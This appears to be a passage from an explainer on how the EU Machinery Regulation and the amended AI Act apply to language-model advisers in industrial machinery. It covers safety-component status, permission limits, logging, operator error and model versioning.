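In December 2026, manufacturers are still working under the older Machinery Directive. The new regulation will replace it in January, with no period in which both laws apply, according to the testing company TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity rules to December 2027, but the July amendment does not include this delay.

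Under the new definition, an AI component is a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger their health and safety. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that AI that only assists users or optimizes performance does not automatically face the high-risk duties, provided its failure poses no such danger.

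The language model's permissions could affect whether it legally counts as a safety component. If it can only adjust comfort weights within tested ranges, its supplier has a good argument that it doesn't. If it can loosen a pressure limit, its failure could endanger people, so it could count as one even if the supplier sells it as an energy-saving assistant. Being a safety component makes AI in a product high-risk only if the product also falls under rules that require an outside conformity assessment.

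The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI make a similar distinction. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, in critical infrastructure, they cover AI that directly protects physical integrity, but not functions that only inform or optimize. An AI adviser for a district heating network would probably not count as high-risk under that draft.

The amendment moved most of the AI requirements for machinery out of the AI Act. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, describes the change as late and contentious.

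Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that the move leaves manufacturers without equivalent AI rules for up to two years. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a person and doesn't brake, leaving no record of why. The AI Act would have filled only part of this gap, because its duties for AI in products were originally due in August 2027. The delay compared with the old timetable is therefore one year. The Machinery Regulation's general safety rules will also apply from January.

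The Machinery Regulation's scope clause, as reproduced by Certifico, excludes motor vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle-approval law. Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to those vehicles either, because the EU intends to include corresponding requirements in the vehicle rules. However, the July amendment lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in such products under a national framework.

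### Requirements that are easy or hard to meet

Several requirements in the Machinery Regulation (Council of the EU, 2023) suit a design that limits the language model's authority. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. A server that enforces a list of editable settings with tested ranges directly prevents such changes, whereas a system that accepts any speed limit from the language model that passes a format check does not.

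The rules on lost connections require that an interruption not cause a hazard, change the machine's parameters in an uncontrolled way or prevent the machine from stopping. A timed return to tested defaults, as described earlier, can meet these requirements if engineers have checked it from every state in which it might happen. Emergency stops must work in every operating mode, which is simple to ensure if the stop circuit doesn't pass through the language model.

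Keeping records should also be easy. The regulation requires manufacturers to enable a five-year log of interventions and safety-software versions. In machines with self-evolving behaviour, software-based safety systems must also be able to record their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for one year. If the system updates 288 times a day and the request, reply and check for each update together take up 10 kilobytes, a year of records takes up about one gigabyte. It is less clear whether a language model counts as self-evolving if its stored notes change but its parameters don't.

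The regulation also requires that reasonably foreseeable operator mistakes not lead to hazardous situations, which is harder to satisfy. An engineer can check every button on a control panel, but an operator can type any sentence into a text box, including one with the wrong vessel, unit or time. The manufacturer's best argument is that no update the software accepts can create a hazard, whatever the operator typed. Each limit that the language model can loosen weakens this argument.

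The Council of the EU's text requires machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy to tell operators, where relevant, what they are going to do and why, in a form that operators can understand. A language model can write fluent reasons, but the content should come from the controller's plan and active limits because the requirement covers the machine's planned actions.

The machine must be able to list the installed software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to that software. This is harder with a cloud model, because the supplier may update it without notice, and the manufacturer may then not know which version interpreted a request on the day of an accident. Running a fixed version on a local computer solves that problem. A manufacturer that uses a cloud model should be able to show that the machine stays safe whatever the model replies, and also if it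 doesn't reply.
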